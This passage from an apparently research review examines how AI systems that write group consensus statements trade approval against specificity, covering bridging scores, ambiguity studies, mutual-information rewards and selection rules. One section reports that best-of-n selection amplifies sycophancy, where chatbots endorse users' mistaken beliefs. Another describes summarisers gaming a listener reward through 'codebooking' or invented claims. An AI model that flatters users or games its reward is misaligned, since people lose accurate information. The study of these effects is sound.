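Participants answered open questions online and voted on one another's answers, and an algorithm estimated the votes they hadn't cast. The researchers used two bridging scores to pick the answers most likely to appeal to all sides. One score was the lowest agreement rate in any group. A GPT-4 model then extracted the distinct ideas and reworded them, with instructions to keep the participants' own phrases. Native speakers and representatives of all sides reviewed the wording, and then everybody rated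 the final statements on a five-point scale and ranked them. "Agree" and "strongly agree" both counted as agreement.

The process produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to residents of the region. The table shows three of each. The ranking score awards one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on, and weights the three groups equally.

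| Statement | Addressed to | Lowest-group agreement | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | leaders | 92% | 0.88 |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | leaders | 94% | 0.29 |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | leaders | 90% | 0.27 |
| Recognise both peoples' right of self-determination | residents | 96% | 0.43 |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | residents | 93% | 0.50 |
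| Demand the end of occupation and settlement expansion | residents | 84% | 0.47 |

The messages to residents fit the researchers' concern that seeking agreement makes statements vaguer. The statement about self-determination, which leaves open how many states there should be and where, had the highest agreement of all ten, and the demand to end occupation and settlement expansion had the lowest. But the call for a ceasefire and the release of hostages also asks for definite actions, and its agreement rate was within a point of the rate for promoting human dignity. Differences this small mean little, because one person's vote would have changed a group's rate by 2.5 points if the 120 participants had split evenly into three groups.

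The rankings revealed preferences that the agreement rates did not. The ceasefire demand's score of 0.88 implies that about three-quarters of participants or more, averaged across the groups, put it first, yet three of the other four demands had slightly higher agreement rates. The demand about occupation had the lowest agreement, so a system that chose statements by agreement alone would have put it last, but participants ranked it almost as high as the best-placed message to residents.

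However, these results can't show how agreement changes with concreteness. Konya and colleagues published only statements that had passed the bridging stage and that the partners meant to make public, so any answers too specific to pass are missing. They also didn't score the statements for concreteness. Their claim is a judgment based on their experience of running such a process with self-selected peacebuilders rather than a cross-section of either public.

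The project also produced agreement on an ambiguous statement, and the votes did not reveal the ambiguity. In the first dialogue, Israeli Jews agreed that justifying the attack of October 7th crossed a red line. When Israeli and Palestinian facilitators reviewed the results, a concern arose that this would forbid any explanation of why the attack had happened. They decided that the red line covered claims that the attack was morally right, but not analysis of its causes.

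### Do ambiguous statements win more support?

Konya, Thorburn and Bakker later worked with Dong on DELTA, the measure of how far raters disagree about which cases a statement permits. They expected ambiguous statements to win support across divides, because ambiguity lets people put off their disagreement until somebody has to apply the statement. Their data did not support this expectation.

The study used four discussions from Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. One, from 2015, was about regulating Uber in Taiwan. The other three, from 2022, were about consumption, housing and energy in Austrian climate policy. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote, and each discussion had two. A statement's bridging score was the lower of the two groups' agreement rates. Simulated raters scored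 the statements for ambiguity.

Polis doesn't show every statement to every participant, so the researchers left out statements that few people had voted on. Their main cut-off required a response from at least 20 per cent of each group, which left between 63 and 133 statements per discussion. They also tried many other cut-offs and found no stable positive correlation between ambiguity and bridging at any of them. In the Uber and consumption discussions, the rank correlation stayed between −0.30 and +0.16, and the 95 per cent interval always included zero. In the energy discussion, the correlation was negative at every cut-off. For cut-offs from 10 to 40 per cent, it lay between −0.14 and −0.30 and the interval excluded zero. Dong and colleagues call the energy result suggestive because it appeared in only one of the four discussions and was weaker when they correlated the raw scores instead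 of the ranks.

The method of counting votes could have favoured ambiguous statements, because the agreement rate excludes passes. If 60 members of a group agree with a statement, 30 disagree and 10 pass, the agreement rate is about 67 per cent. If vaguer wording leads 20 of the opponents to pass instead, the rate rises to about 86 per cent with no new supporters. Despite this possible advantage, ambiguous statements did not have higher bridging scores.

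But the analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit. With 133 statements, a correlation must exceed about 0.17 to be distinguishable from chance, and with 63 it must exceed about 0.25. Errors in the ambiguity scores also weaken any correlation. For the university speech policies, the simulation's scores correlated with human scores at 0.48. If the simulation is about as accurate here and its errors are random, a true correlation of 0.30 would be measured as roughly 0.14. Translation may have added errors, since GPT-5 translated every statement from Chinese or German before the simulated raters judged it.

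The analysis also measures ambiguity, which is not quite what Konya and colleagues were worried about. A platitude gets a low DELTA score when raters agree that it permits nearly everything, so popular platitudes could pull the correlation down to zero or below. Even a perfectly accurate analysis could therefore find no benefit from ambiguity while agreement still favoured bland statements.

Dong and colleagues' second analysis used the Habermas Machine's statements, which participants in a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK had rated for agreement on a seven-point scale. Many groups in the assembly discussed the same questions. The researchers took the draft and the revised statement that each group had ranked highest. They kept only the groups that had begun with at least one supporter and one opponent of the proposal, which left 1,706 ratings. For each of eight questions, they ordered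 the statements from least to most ambiguous, then pooled the questions.

As ambiguity rose, the share of "strongly agree" ratings fell significantly. The share of "slightly agree" and neutral ratings rose by about as much, and the share of people who disagreed changed only modestly. Dong and colleagues conclude that ambiguity makes supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

That reading is plausible, but nobody rated a clear and an ambiguous version of the same statement. A difference between groups could produce the same pattern. When a group is sharply divided, the generator may hedge, and the members may feel lukewarm about any joint statement. Requiring one supporter and one opponent ensures some initial disagreement, but it doesn't make the groups equally divided. The researchers also didn't adjust for length. A longer statement gives raters more clauses to interpret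 differently and participants more chances to find something they don't quite like.

### Strong and slight agreement

How a system counts endorsement determines whether a shift from strong to slight agreement affects which statement it chooses. Here are 100 invented ratings of a clear statement and 100 of an ambiguous one, with the kind of shift Dong and colleagues found.

| Rating | Clear statement | Ambiguous statement |
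|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree (7) | 40 | 25 |
| Agree (6) | 25 | 25 |
| Slightly agree (5) | 15 | 25 |
| Neutral (4) | 10 | 15 |
| Disagree (2) | 10 | 10 |
| **Share who agree at least slightly** | 80% | 75% |
| **Average rating** | 5.65 | 5.30 |
| **Lowest rating** | 2 | 2 |

The ambiguous statement has 15 fewer "strongly agree" ratings than the clear one, but ten of those became "slightly agree", so the share of people who agree falls by only five points. If all 15 had become "slightly agree", the share would not have changed, but the average rating would still have fallen. The lowest rating is the same for both statements, so a rule based only on the least satisfied person's rating gives no reason to prefer the clear one.

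Konya and colleagues counted "agree" and "strongly agree" alike, and Polis votes don't record degrees of agreement, so neither measure would penalise a statement that turned strong supporters into mild ones. The 2022 system by Bakker and colleagues maximised average predicted endorsement, so it could penalise this drop in support, provided its reward model had learned to predict it. The model's training data left out near-ties, so it could learn from a participant who rated one draft 7 and another 5, but not from one who rated them 7 and 6.

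In the Habermas Machine's simulated election, a person who agrees strongly with draft A and slightly with draft B ranks A above B. The ranking therefore shows that the person agrees less with B, but not how much less.

Some of the pressure towards bland statements may thus come from counting yes/no answers rather than from seeking agreement itself. Before adding a term that rewards specificity, a designer could collect graded ratings or rankings and see how much of the problem remains. This would help only to the extent that people rate vague statements lower.

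### When people write for approval

A direct test would compare statements from writers told to seek approval with statements from writers told only to write a good one. No study described here includes the second group, but several have measured the content of statements written to win agreement.

In a comparison with human mediators, summarised by Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*, participants often preferred the Habermas Machine's statements on clarity, informativeness and perceived impartiality. So selecting statements by predicted approval did not make them seem emptier to readers than statements written by people. But human mediators also look for words that everyone can accept, so both sets of statements came from a search for agreement. Readers may also find a statement informative because it explains the group's arguments well, even if it commits the group to very little.

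Ravi and colleagues ran their own study in which people, rather than an AI, wrote the drafts. They used Agora, an online tool for practising finding consensus, and asked 44 university students in the United States to draft policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should prefer domestic to foreign job applicants. After each draft, GPT-4.1 used the system's interviews with 90 people about these topics to predict how far each person would support the policy, from 0 to 100. Students then revised their drafts to raise the total predicted support. The study included a leaderboard, and the most successful students earned a $50 bonus on top of their $10 fee.

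Some of the students could open each interviewee's profile and listen to recordings of that person's experiences and reasons. A control group saw only how predicted support was distributed and how it changed.

The researchers scored the quality of the drafts separately from their predicted support. They adapted their specificity scale from a scheme for coding statutes:

| Specificity | Meaning | Example |
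|---|---|---|
| 0 | an aspiration that anyone could share | "Hiring should be fair to everyone" |
| 1 | a direction without details | "Minimum wage should be raised" |
| 2 | at least one concrete parameter | "Raise the minimum wage to $15" |
| 3 | several parameters, often linked | a rise to $18, paid for by a tax on the richest 1%, with help for small businesses |

The rubric also awards up to two points for giving reasons and one for acknowledging other perspectives. A composite score gives these two dimensions and specificity equal weight, and is zero for anything that isn't a genuine policy statement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the statements. On 12 trial statements, its specificity scores had closely matched those of two human coders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

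Specificity averaged 1.68 among students who had the profiles and 1.57 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.635). Both averages fall between the specificity of "raise the minimum wage" and that of "raise it to $15". So students competing for predicted support did not generally resort to platitudes. The topic made a much larger difference than the profiles. Converted to the same scale, students with profiles averaged about 2.0 on wages and 1.3 on hiring, although everyone did the wage task first, so fatigue may explain part of the gap.

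In both groups, predicted support rose from around 50 per cent to between 70 and 75 per cent. Students with profiles acknowledged other perspectives far more often than the control group did (0.59 against 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1), but their predicted support ended no higher.

In interviews, some students described vagueness as a tactic. One student in the control group tried to sound neutral by adding words that "kind of mask the meaning of the statement itself". Another, who had the profiles, concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". These tactics change a draft's length in opposite directions, which is a reason not to treat length as a sign of vagueness. A third student added a subsidy for small businesses and complained that the model had not taken it into account. If concrete additions often fail to raise predicted support, writers have little reason to make them.

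Ravi and colleagues acknowledge that their incentive may have worked against specificity, and they suggest giving users feedback on quality alongside predicted support. But because all 44 students were seeking support, the study can't show whether seeking it made their drafts less specific. The reported specificity scores are also averages over each student's successive drafts, so they don't show whether a typical draft became vaguer as its support rose.

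The students were learning what raised GPT-4.1's predictions. The researchers checked those predictions against the interviewees' stated positions on two fixed proposals, one of them a $30 minimum wage, and found them 82 per cent accurate. But they didn't ask the interviewees about the students' drafts, so vague wording may have raised the predictions more than it would have pleased the interviewees.

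### The writer's habits

Pressure to agree doesn't always produce abstract language. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which 24 players repeatedly described the same abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, the players were paired at random, wrote their descriptions separately, and then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers varied the share of AI agents among the players from none to 75 per cent.

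With 12.5 per cent agents, the group converged on language mainly from the humans, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 75 per cent agents, it converged about as strongly, but on the agents' language about triangles and squares. The average concreteness of the words fell from 2.986 with few agents to 2.724 with many, based on the dictionary ratings by Brysbaert and colleagues. The number of ideas per ten words also fell slightly, from 5.42 to 5.32. In a questionnaire afterwards, human players reported agreeing less with the final description when agents dominated the group.

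Chen and colleagues appear to have run only one group in each condition, since they count three agents in total in the 12.5 per cent condition and six humans in the 75 per cent condition. The figures might have differed if the first group had seen a kite instead of a rabbit. Comparing many individual descriptions doesn't solve this, because members of a group that has reached consensus write much the same thing. The agents also came from a single model family, and the task was to describe a shape, which doesn't commit anyone to a policy.

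Still, both groups had the same incentive to agree, and how concrete the result was seems to have depended on who did most of the writing. If consensus statements work similarly, some of their vagueness may come from how the generator usually writes. Changing the selection rule would then reduce vagueness less than training or prompting the generator differently.

### How selection can amplify a weak tendency

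The Polis and Habermas Machine analyses tested for correlations among existing statements. Choosing the draft with the highest predicted approval from many can turn a weak correlation into a strong preference.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the effect for a different fault, the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Let g be 1 for an answer that has the fault and 0 for one that doesn't. Let U be the answer's position in the reward model's ranking, from 0 for the bottom to 1 for the top. Best-of-n selection then changes the frequency of the fault by

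n · Cov(g, U^(n−1)).

The covariance (Cov) is positive if answers with the fault tend to have higher values of U^(n−1). When n is large, U^(n−1) is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring answers. For example, with n = 16, an answer halfway up the ranking has a value of 0.5^15, or about 0.00003. So the result depends mostly on how common the fault is among the highest-scoring answers.

The same formula applies if g stands for vagueness and U for a draft's position by predicted approval. Suppose half of a generator's drafts are vague, and consider two ways in which vagueness might be related to approval:

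| Share of drafts that are vague | Correlation with approval rank | Vague winners, one draft | Vague winners, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises steadily from 40% at the bottom to 60% at the top | 0.12 | 50% | 59% |
| 45% in the lower nine-tenths, 95% in the top tenth | 0.16 | 50% | 86% |

These numbers are invented, but both correlations are small enough that a study of 100 statements could miss them. In the second case, selection would still make six out of seven winning statements vague.

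Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Shapira and colleagues generated answers that endorsed a user's mistake and answers that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer from a growing number of candidates, endorsement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. By analogy, if group members do mark down ambiguous drafts, and the reward model has learned this, choosing from more drafts would make the selected statements clearer.

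Predicting the direction requires knowing how approval differs among drafts written for the same group. The Polis analysis compared statements by different authors, and the Habermas Machine analysis compared statements for different groups. The public data from the citizens' assembly allow a closer test, because they contain 2,693 statements, including the candidates that lost the participants' vote, and each participant's ratings. Dong and colleagues scored only the winners. Scoring all four candidates that a group saw in a round could show whether its members preferred the vaguer ones, without the differences between more and less divided groups affecting the comparison. This test would still leave out the drafts that the system discarded before participants could rate them.

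## How can a statement be rewarded for being informative?

An informativeness reward depends on what a reader could work out from a statement about its source. If a stranger can't tell whether "taxes should be fair" came from a meeting of landlords or of tenants, the statement gets a low score. By contrast, a concreteness score depends on the statement's words, and an ambiguity score depends on how people apply the statement. Language models can estimate informativeness from the probabilities they assign to text, without word ratings or a pool of test cases. But the designer first has to decide what the reader should be able to work out.

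### Three things a reader could learn

A statement might help a reader identify which question a group answered, how its opinions differ from those of other groups, or which policy it supports. Suppose a reader sees one of the invented statements below and has to choose which of four questions it answers (smoking at home, sugar taxes, alcohol prices or cycle helmets), which of four groups that discussed smoking at home produced it, and which of four possible rules that group wants. The table gives the chance of getting each choice right, compared with 25 per cent for a blind guess.

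| Statement | Question | Group | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| We must balance personal freedom and public health | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| People hold sincere and differing views about smoking at home | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| On smoking at home, some of us fear for the health services and others for democracy | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Nobody should smoke at home in a room with a child | 100% | 25% | 100% |

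These figures assume that only one group mentioned democracy and that all four groups want the rule about children. A reward for identifying the group gives no credit to the rule about children, because any of the groups could have written it. It gives full marks to the third statement, which describes the group's disagreement without settling any of it. A reward for identifying the question gives the last three statements the same score.

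Specificity, in the sense of what a statement rules out, is closest to identifying the policy. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) defines this kind of usefulness for a listener who has a set of possible actions and a reward for each action in each situation. A message is useful to the extent that acting on it increases the listener's reward. The account concerns explanations, but the listener could also be a council officer who must choose one of the four rules and whose reward depends on how well the rule suits the group. Under this definition, the remark about democracy gets no reward unless it changes the officer's choice. The drawback is that somebody has to list the rival policies for every question.

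Most published methods need no such list, because they reward a text for identifying its source.

### Subtracting the probability of saying it anyway

Let o be a group's opinions and s a statement. Pointwise mutual information measures how much one tells us about the other:

PMI(s, o) = log [ p(s, o) / (p(s) · p(o)) ] = log p(s | o) − log p(s).

The second step uses p(s, o) = p(s | o) · p(o), where p(s | o) is the probability that the generator writes s after reading the opinions. p(s) is the probability that it writes s without knowing which group it is writing for. A platitude is about as likely either way, so its PMI is small. The average PMI over all pairs of statements and opinions is the mutual information between them.

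Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, introduced this score to dialogue generation, where chatbots were answering all kinds of messages with "I don't know". Researchers in speech recognition had used mutual information as an objective since the 1980s. Li and colleagues added a weight λ that controls the penalty for generic replies. In the notation used here, their score is

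log p(s | o) − λ log p(s) = (1 − λ) · log p(s | o) + λ · PMI(s, o).

The score is the ordinary likelihood at λ = 0 and measures only information at λ = 1. For example, a platitude might have a log-probability of −20 given the opinions and −22 without them, while a specific statement might have −30 given the opinions and −45 without them.

| λ | Platitude | Specific statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −30 |
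| 0.25 | −14.5 | −18.75 |
| 10/23 ≈ 0.43 | −10.43 | −10.43 |
| 0.5 | −9 | −7.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 15 |

The platitude scores higher at λ = 0 because it is the more probable text, but the specific statement scores higher once λ exceeds 10/23. With natural logarithms, the bottom row means that reading the opinions makes the platitude about seven times as probable and the specific statement about three million times as probable.

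This λ balances information against the likelihood of the text, which is not the same as approval. The objective J replaces likelihood with predicted endorsement, and I(s) would be the plain difference log p(s | o) − log p(s).

The threshold also depends on how the score accounts for length, since each extra token lowers a log-probability. If the platitude has 10 tokens and the specific statement 20, dividing their log-probabilities given the opinions by length gives −2 and −1.5, so the specific statement scores higher even at λ = 0. Li and colleagues added a separate term for length, while *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) uses averages per token.

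### What to leave out of the baseline

The simplest way to estimate p(s) is to run the same model on a prompt with an input removed. Jeong and colleagues replace the input with a fixed phrase such as "(no summary available)". This baseline also reflects the model's habits, so subtracting it penalises phrases that the model tends to write regardless of what the group thinks.

The designer's choice of what to remove determines what the score rewards. If q is the question,

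log p(s | q, o) − log p(s) = [log p(s | q, o) − log p(s | q)] + [log p(s | q) − log p(s)].

The first bracket measures how much information the statement gives about the opinions to a reader who already knows the question, and the second measures how much it gives about the question. A draft that does little more than repeat the question might have log-probabilities of −20 given the question and opinions, −20.5 given the question alone and −50 given neither. It scores 30, but 29.5 of that comes from naming the topic. The designer must keep the question in both prompts to reward only what the opinions contributed.

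*Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (2026) also calculates this difference, but for each token, to find how much each token of a response depends on user-specific information in the prompt. In a consensus system, the same calculation could show which words of a draft came from the group and which are filler. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) instead uses PMI in training, to set how far apart the model should score a preferred and a rejected response. A system could also do a similar subtraction with embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers, by subtracting the embedding of a generic baseline text from that of a draft.

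These calculations need the model's token probabilities, which some commercial providers withhold. Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, tested whether a model can supply the probabilities when prompted for them. One test set came from an experiment in which people read a word and gave the first word that came to mind. After "shove", 94 per cent answered "push", which makes up only 0.05 per cent of answers overall. The PMI is therefore log(0.94/0.0005) ≈ 7.5. Across three datasets, the best methods' rankings of pairs had a correlation of up to 0.78 with the true ranking.

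On two of the three, the main difficulty was estimating the base rate, which is how common the answer is overall. For a consensus statement, the base rate is how often groups in general would produce it. A model that underestimates how common a view is would therefore treat an ordinary statement as distinctive.

### Early results with chatbots

In Li and colleagues' film-subtitle training data, the phrase "I don't know" appeared in 0.45 per cent of sentences. Yet that phrase and three other stock replies made up 32 per cent of the ordinary model's output.

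They trained the model as usual and used the new score only to choose a reply, so they could adjust λ without retraining. One version subtracted λ log p(s) while the model generated the reply. The other generated a list of complete replies and reranked them with a reverse model, which estimated the probability of the original message given the reply. The two scores are equivalent in theory by Bayes' rule, but they behaved differently in practice. BLEU measures overlap with replies that people wrote, and higher is better.

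| Method | BLEU, Twitter | BLEU, film dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | 4.31 | 1.28 |
| Subtracting the baseline | 4.86 | 1.74 |
| Reranking with the reverse model | 5.22 | 1.44 |

Reranking helped less on film dialogue, which Li and colleagues attribute to nearly all the candidates being bland already. Best-of-n selection of consensus statements has the same weakness, since it can't pick an informative statement if every candidate is bland.

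Crowdworkers compared pairs of replies to 1,000 Twitter messages and preferred the reranked replies to the ordinary ones by an average margin of 0.11 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.14). However, they were told to prefer replies that were more specific to the message, so the comparison shows that the method made replies more specific, but not that people would have liked them better without that instruction.

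Subtracting the baseline also penalized good grammar, not just clichés, because fluent text is more probable. As a result, the model sometimes chose ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues dealt with this by applying the penalty only to the first few words. Reranking mostly avoided the problem because the ordinary model had already written grammatical candidates.

### A listener that guesses the source

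The reverse model is a simple example of a listener, a second model that predicts the source from the text. The Rational Speech Acts framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, gives a fuller account of listeners. In it, a speaker chooses words by considering how a listener would interpret them, and the listener interprets the words with that reasoning in mind.

The starting point is a literal listener, who knows only how likely each source is to produce each text. Given N groups with opinions o₁ to o_N, all equally likely beforehand, the literal listener's belief that statement s came from group i is

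L₀(oᵢ | s) = p(s | oᵢ) / Σⱼ p(s | oⱼ).

Taking logarithms and adding log N to both sides gives

log L₀(oᵢ | s) + log N = log p(s | oᵢ) − log [ (1/N) · Σⱼ p(s | oⱼ) ].

The right-hand side is the likelihood ratio again, with p(s) estimated as the average over the listed groups. But this version can't exceed log N, which is 1.39 for four groups, while the specific statement in the earlier example scored 15. Once the listener is sure which group wrote a statement, making it more unusual doesn't raise the score. The score also depends on which groups are on the list. A statement that easily identifies a group of tenants among groups of landlords may not distinguish that group from other groups of tenants.

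The next steps add the speaker's reasoning. Suppose group A accepts the draft "the minimum wage should be at least £11" but no higher figure, while group B accepts "at least £14" and therefore also "at least £11", and these are the only two drafts. A literal listener who reads "at least £11" gives each group a probability of one half, but one who reads "at least £14" is certain that the group is B.

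A pragmatic speaker picks drafts in proportion to how well they would lead the literal listener to the right group. For B, the weights are 1/2 for "at least £11" and 1 for the other draft, so the speaker picks "at least £11" one time in three. For A, the speaker can only pick "at least £11". A pragmatic listener who knows this and reads "at least £11" compares 1 with 1/3 and concludes that there is a 75 per cent probability that the statement came from A.

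A mild statement can be informative if readers assume that the group said as much as it could agree on. The member of the smoking group who wanted a complete ban may have reasoned this way when rejecting a ban limited to homes with children. But this reasoning is sound only if the generator searches for the strongest statement the group will accept, and selecting for approval alone doesn't require that.

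### GLIMPSE and peer reviews

*GLIMPSE* (Darrin, Arous and colleagues, 2024) used this framework to summarise peer reviews of scientific papers. The person who decides on a paper needs to know where its reviewers differ, but summarisers usually keep what the reviews have in common. GLIMPSE takes sentences from the reviews, or short summaries of them, and scores how well a listener could tell which review each one came from. "I believe it should be accepted" identifies its author if only one reviewer wrote it, but a sentence saying the paper is well written doesn't if two reviewers wrote it.

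Their uniqueness score measures how far the listener's beliefs are from an even split (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution). With two reviews, it is zero when the listener can't choose and log 2 ≈ 0.69 when the listener is certain. The score measures the listener's confidence, not whether the listener is right. This hardly matters for a sentence copied from a known review, but a newly written consensus statement could score well by strongly resembling another group's opinions. The probability that the listener gives to the correct group would therefore be a better reward.

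In an automatic test, a program guessed the source of each summary by comparing its meaning with that of the reviews. It was right 66 per cent of the time for sentences GLIMPSE chose for their uniqueness, 46 per cent for random sentences and 76 per cent for summaries by a small Llama model. But graduate students in computing, who could also answer that the source was hard to guess, identified it for 93.75 per cent of the GLIMPSE summaries and 85.18 per cent of the Llama ones. The GLIMPSE summaries averaged 111 characters and the Llama ones 1,920.

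The shorter text is more impressive than the gap between GLIMPSE and Llama. Eight students made only 89 judgements across three methods, so if each method received about a third of them, that gap is two or three judgements.

Darrin and colleagues also tried choosing the sentences that the pragmatic speaker would pick, but this version ranked last on the automatic test. They suspect the cause is "codebooking", in which the speaker fits its choices to one listener model until the text works as a code for that model and its ordinary meaning stops mattering. They also warn that a nonsensical sentence can be chosen simply because no other review contains anything like it.

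GLIMPSE distinguishes the reviewers of one paper from each other. If it were applied unchanged to a citizens' group, it would favour sentences that only one member could have written, which is close to the opposite of a consensus. So the listener's list must contain other groups rather than members of the same group.

### Listeners as training rewards

More recent studies use similar scores in training. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), a speaker model earns a reward when a listener model can answer questions correctly from its text. The researchers kept the listener fixed so that the two models could not develop a private language. *SUMONE* (2026) hides parts of a conversation history and rewards a summary for how accurately and completely a model can reconstruct the hidden parts from it, with a penalty for length. If we hid members' opinions instead, the same reward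 would favour something like a list of everyone's views, without any agreed position.

Jeong and colleagues report the most detailed results. In their experiments, a model reads a scientific paper in pieces and keeps a running summary of at most 500 tokens. Another model then answers multiple-choice questions from the final summary alone. It gains a point for a correct answer, loses a third of a point for a wrong one, and may abstain.

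Their method combines this task score with two information rewards. The prediction reward measures how much the summary raises the probability a model assigns to the correct answers. The consistency reward measures how much the text the summary should be based on raises the probability a model assigns to the summary. The table gives average scores on 338 papers outside the model's training data.

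| Rewards used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 31.3% |
| Task | 54.4% |
| Prediction and consistency | 50.3% |
| Task and prediction | 51.5% |
| Task, prediction and consistency | 66.4% |

Jeong and colleagues included the consistency reward because a prediction reward alone encourages fabrication, since a summary can make the right answer easy to guess by including plausible claims that the source never made. In a consensus system, a generator rewarded for helping a listener recognise a fishing village might add a demand about fishing quotas that no villager had expressed. This might not lower the listener's score, since adding an invented sentence to a true one need not make the source harder to guess. The likelihood ratio log p(s | o) − log p(s) offers better protection, because words that the opinions don't make more probable don't raise the score. The two scores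 are equal if every probability is exact, but estimates of them can fail in different ways.

The evidence that the consistency reward reduces fabrication is mixed. In a second task, tracking what a user wanted during a conversation, leaving out the reward raised the share of false or distorted claims from 4.3 to 6.5 per cent. On the scientific papers, that share was about 1 per cent with the reward and 0.6 per cent without it.

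Selecting updates by the information score worked slightly worse than prompting alone. The researchers generated eight versions of each update to the summary and trained the model to imitate the one with the highest score, which gave an accuracy of 29.1 per cent. They attribute this to the step-by-step task, where the most informative summary of the page just read may leave out something that matters much later. Best-of-n selection may work better for consensus statements, because a generator writes each one all at once.

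The best result also depended on phasing out the information rewards about halfway through training. Keeping them at full strength throughout gave 57.1 per cent. That experiment used the rewards to improve the task score. In a consensus system, specificity may conflict with approval, so removing its reward halfway through could let the bland wording return.

### Recognisable but unrepresentative

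A statement can identify a group by capturing one member's unusual view. Suppose one of the five wage-earners is a lifeguard, and nobody in any other group mentioned lifeguards. These numbers are invented:

| Draft | PMI with the group's opinions | Members who endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| Wages should be fair | 0.5 | 5 |
| At least £11 | 3 | 5 |
| Lifeguards should get double pay in storms | 14 | 1 |

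Rewarding informativeness alone would select the draft about the lifeguards' storm pay. To prevent this, the designer could calculate the score separately for each of the five members' opinions and use the lowest. The storm-pay draft would then score about zero, because four of the opinions don't make it more probable.

But even this score cannot replace predicted endorsement. If another member had written that double pay for lifeguards was absurd, a model that read this opinion might become more likely to write about lifeguards' pay because the subject had come up, and the draft would then gain probability from someone who rejects it. The score can also undervalue real common ground. If most groups in the country would accept £11, "at least £11" would score low because it is not specific to this group, although an employer would still learn something from it.

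### How well likelihood tracks agreement

Blair and Larson score a draft s by log πᵢ(s), its log-probability under the language model πᵢ that represents member i, so their work offers some evidence on how well likelihood measures endorsement. They use a reference model only to propose the next tokens, and don't subtract the draft's log-probability under that model from the score.

Adding the subtraction would be easy. The reference likelihood π_ref is the same for every member, so the lowest score in the group becomes

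minᵢ [log πᵢ(s) − log π_ref(s)] = minᵢ log πᵢ(s) − log π_ref(s).

Without a reward for being informative, a generic statement may score better than a specific one, as one example suggests. Blair and Larson generated statements from the views of 41 people about how to improve Bowling Green and Warren County in Kentucky. They scored each statement by its highest perplexity under any member's model. Perplexity is lower when text is more predictable. Their beam search, which keeps several promising partial statements at each step, achieved the best score, 3.3. Its statement called for affordable housing, better public transport, mental health resources, improved roads and an inclusive community, which would suit many American towns. A prompted version of the Habermas Machine scored much worse, at 14.1, with a statement that mentioned traffic cameras, tenants' rights, arts education and parking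 rules. These results come from a single run.

Blair and Larson do use the subtraction to test whether the members' models respond to the right words. They compared a model given a user's profile with one given an empty profile, on pairs of sentences that differed in a word or two. When the profile specified that it was morning, the log-likelihood difference between the two models changed most where "spaghetti" replaced "pancakes". The other examples, including one about gun control, showed the same pattern. The test was easy, though, because the difference can't change at the tokens before the altered word, which are identical in both sentences.

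As a more demanding check, Blair and Larson asked GPT-4.1 to rank the statements from six methods on behalf of each member, and recorded each statement's worst rank from any member. The table shows the results for four of the methods, averaged over five questions.

| Method | Worst-member perplexity (lower is better) | Worst rank out of 6 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.4 | 3.3 |
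| Beam search | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Token search looking three steps ahead | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 17.1 | 5.4 |

The three methods that select by likelihood have similar perplexities, but their ranks differ widely. The Habermas Machine's perplexity is more than twice that of either token search, yet its rank falls between theirs. So the token searches' large advantage in likelihood gave them little or no advantage in the judge's ranking, which is only a model's estimate of what people would prefer.

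Blair and Larson also have a little evidence from 42 people who had written their opinions on abortion and rated five statements from 1 to 5. They used a Llama model to calculate how probable each statement was as a paraphrase of each person's opinion, averaged per token, and correlated these scores with that person's ratings. The correlation rose as the model was given more of the opinion, from the last quarter up to the full text, but even then Blair and Larson call it "still somewhat low". Longer opinions might improve it.

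Raw likelihood gives predictable phrasing an advantage, which may explain some of the error. Subtracting a baseline would remove that advantage, but could make the predictions worse if people do prefer familiar statements. The same 210 ratings could show which effect is larger.

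## How is specificity weighed against approval?

Once every draft has an approval score and a specificity score, the system needs a rule for choosing between a draft that more people like and a draft that says more. Each rule reflects a judgement about what a consensus statement is for. Suppose a generator has written three drafts for the four people discussing smoking at home. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 1.

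| Draft | Approval | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| A: Children deserve a healthy home | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B: Nobody should smoke in a room with a child | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| C: Smoking in a home where a child lives should carry a £200 fine | 0.60 | 0.95 |

### Four rules and their judgements

| Rule | Setting | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: approval + λ · specificity | λ = 0.2 | A |
| | λ = 0.4 | B |
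| | λ = 0.6 | C |
| Product: approval × specificity | none | C |
| Highest approval above a specificity floor | floor of 0.40 | B |
| Highest specificity above an approval floor | floor of 0.70 | B |

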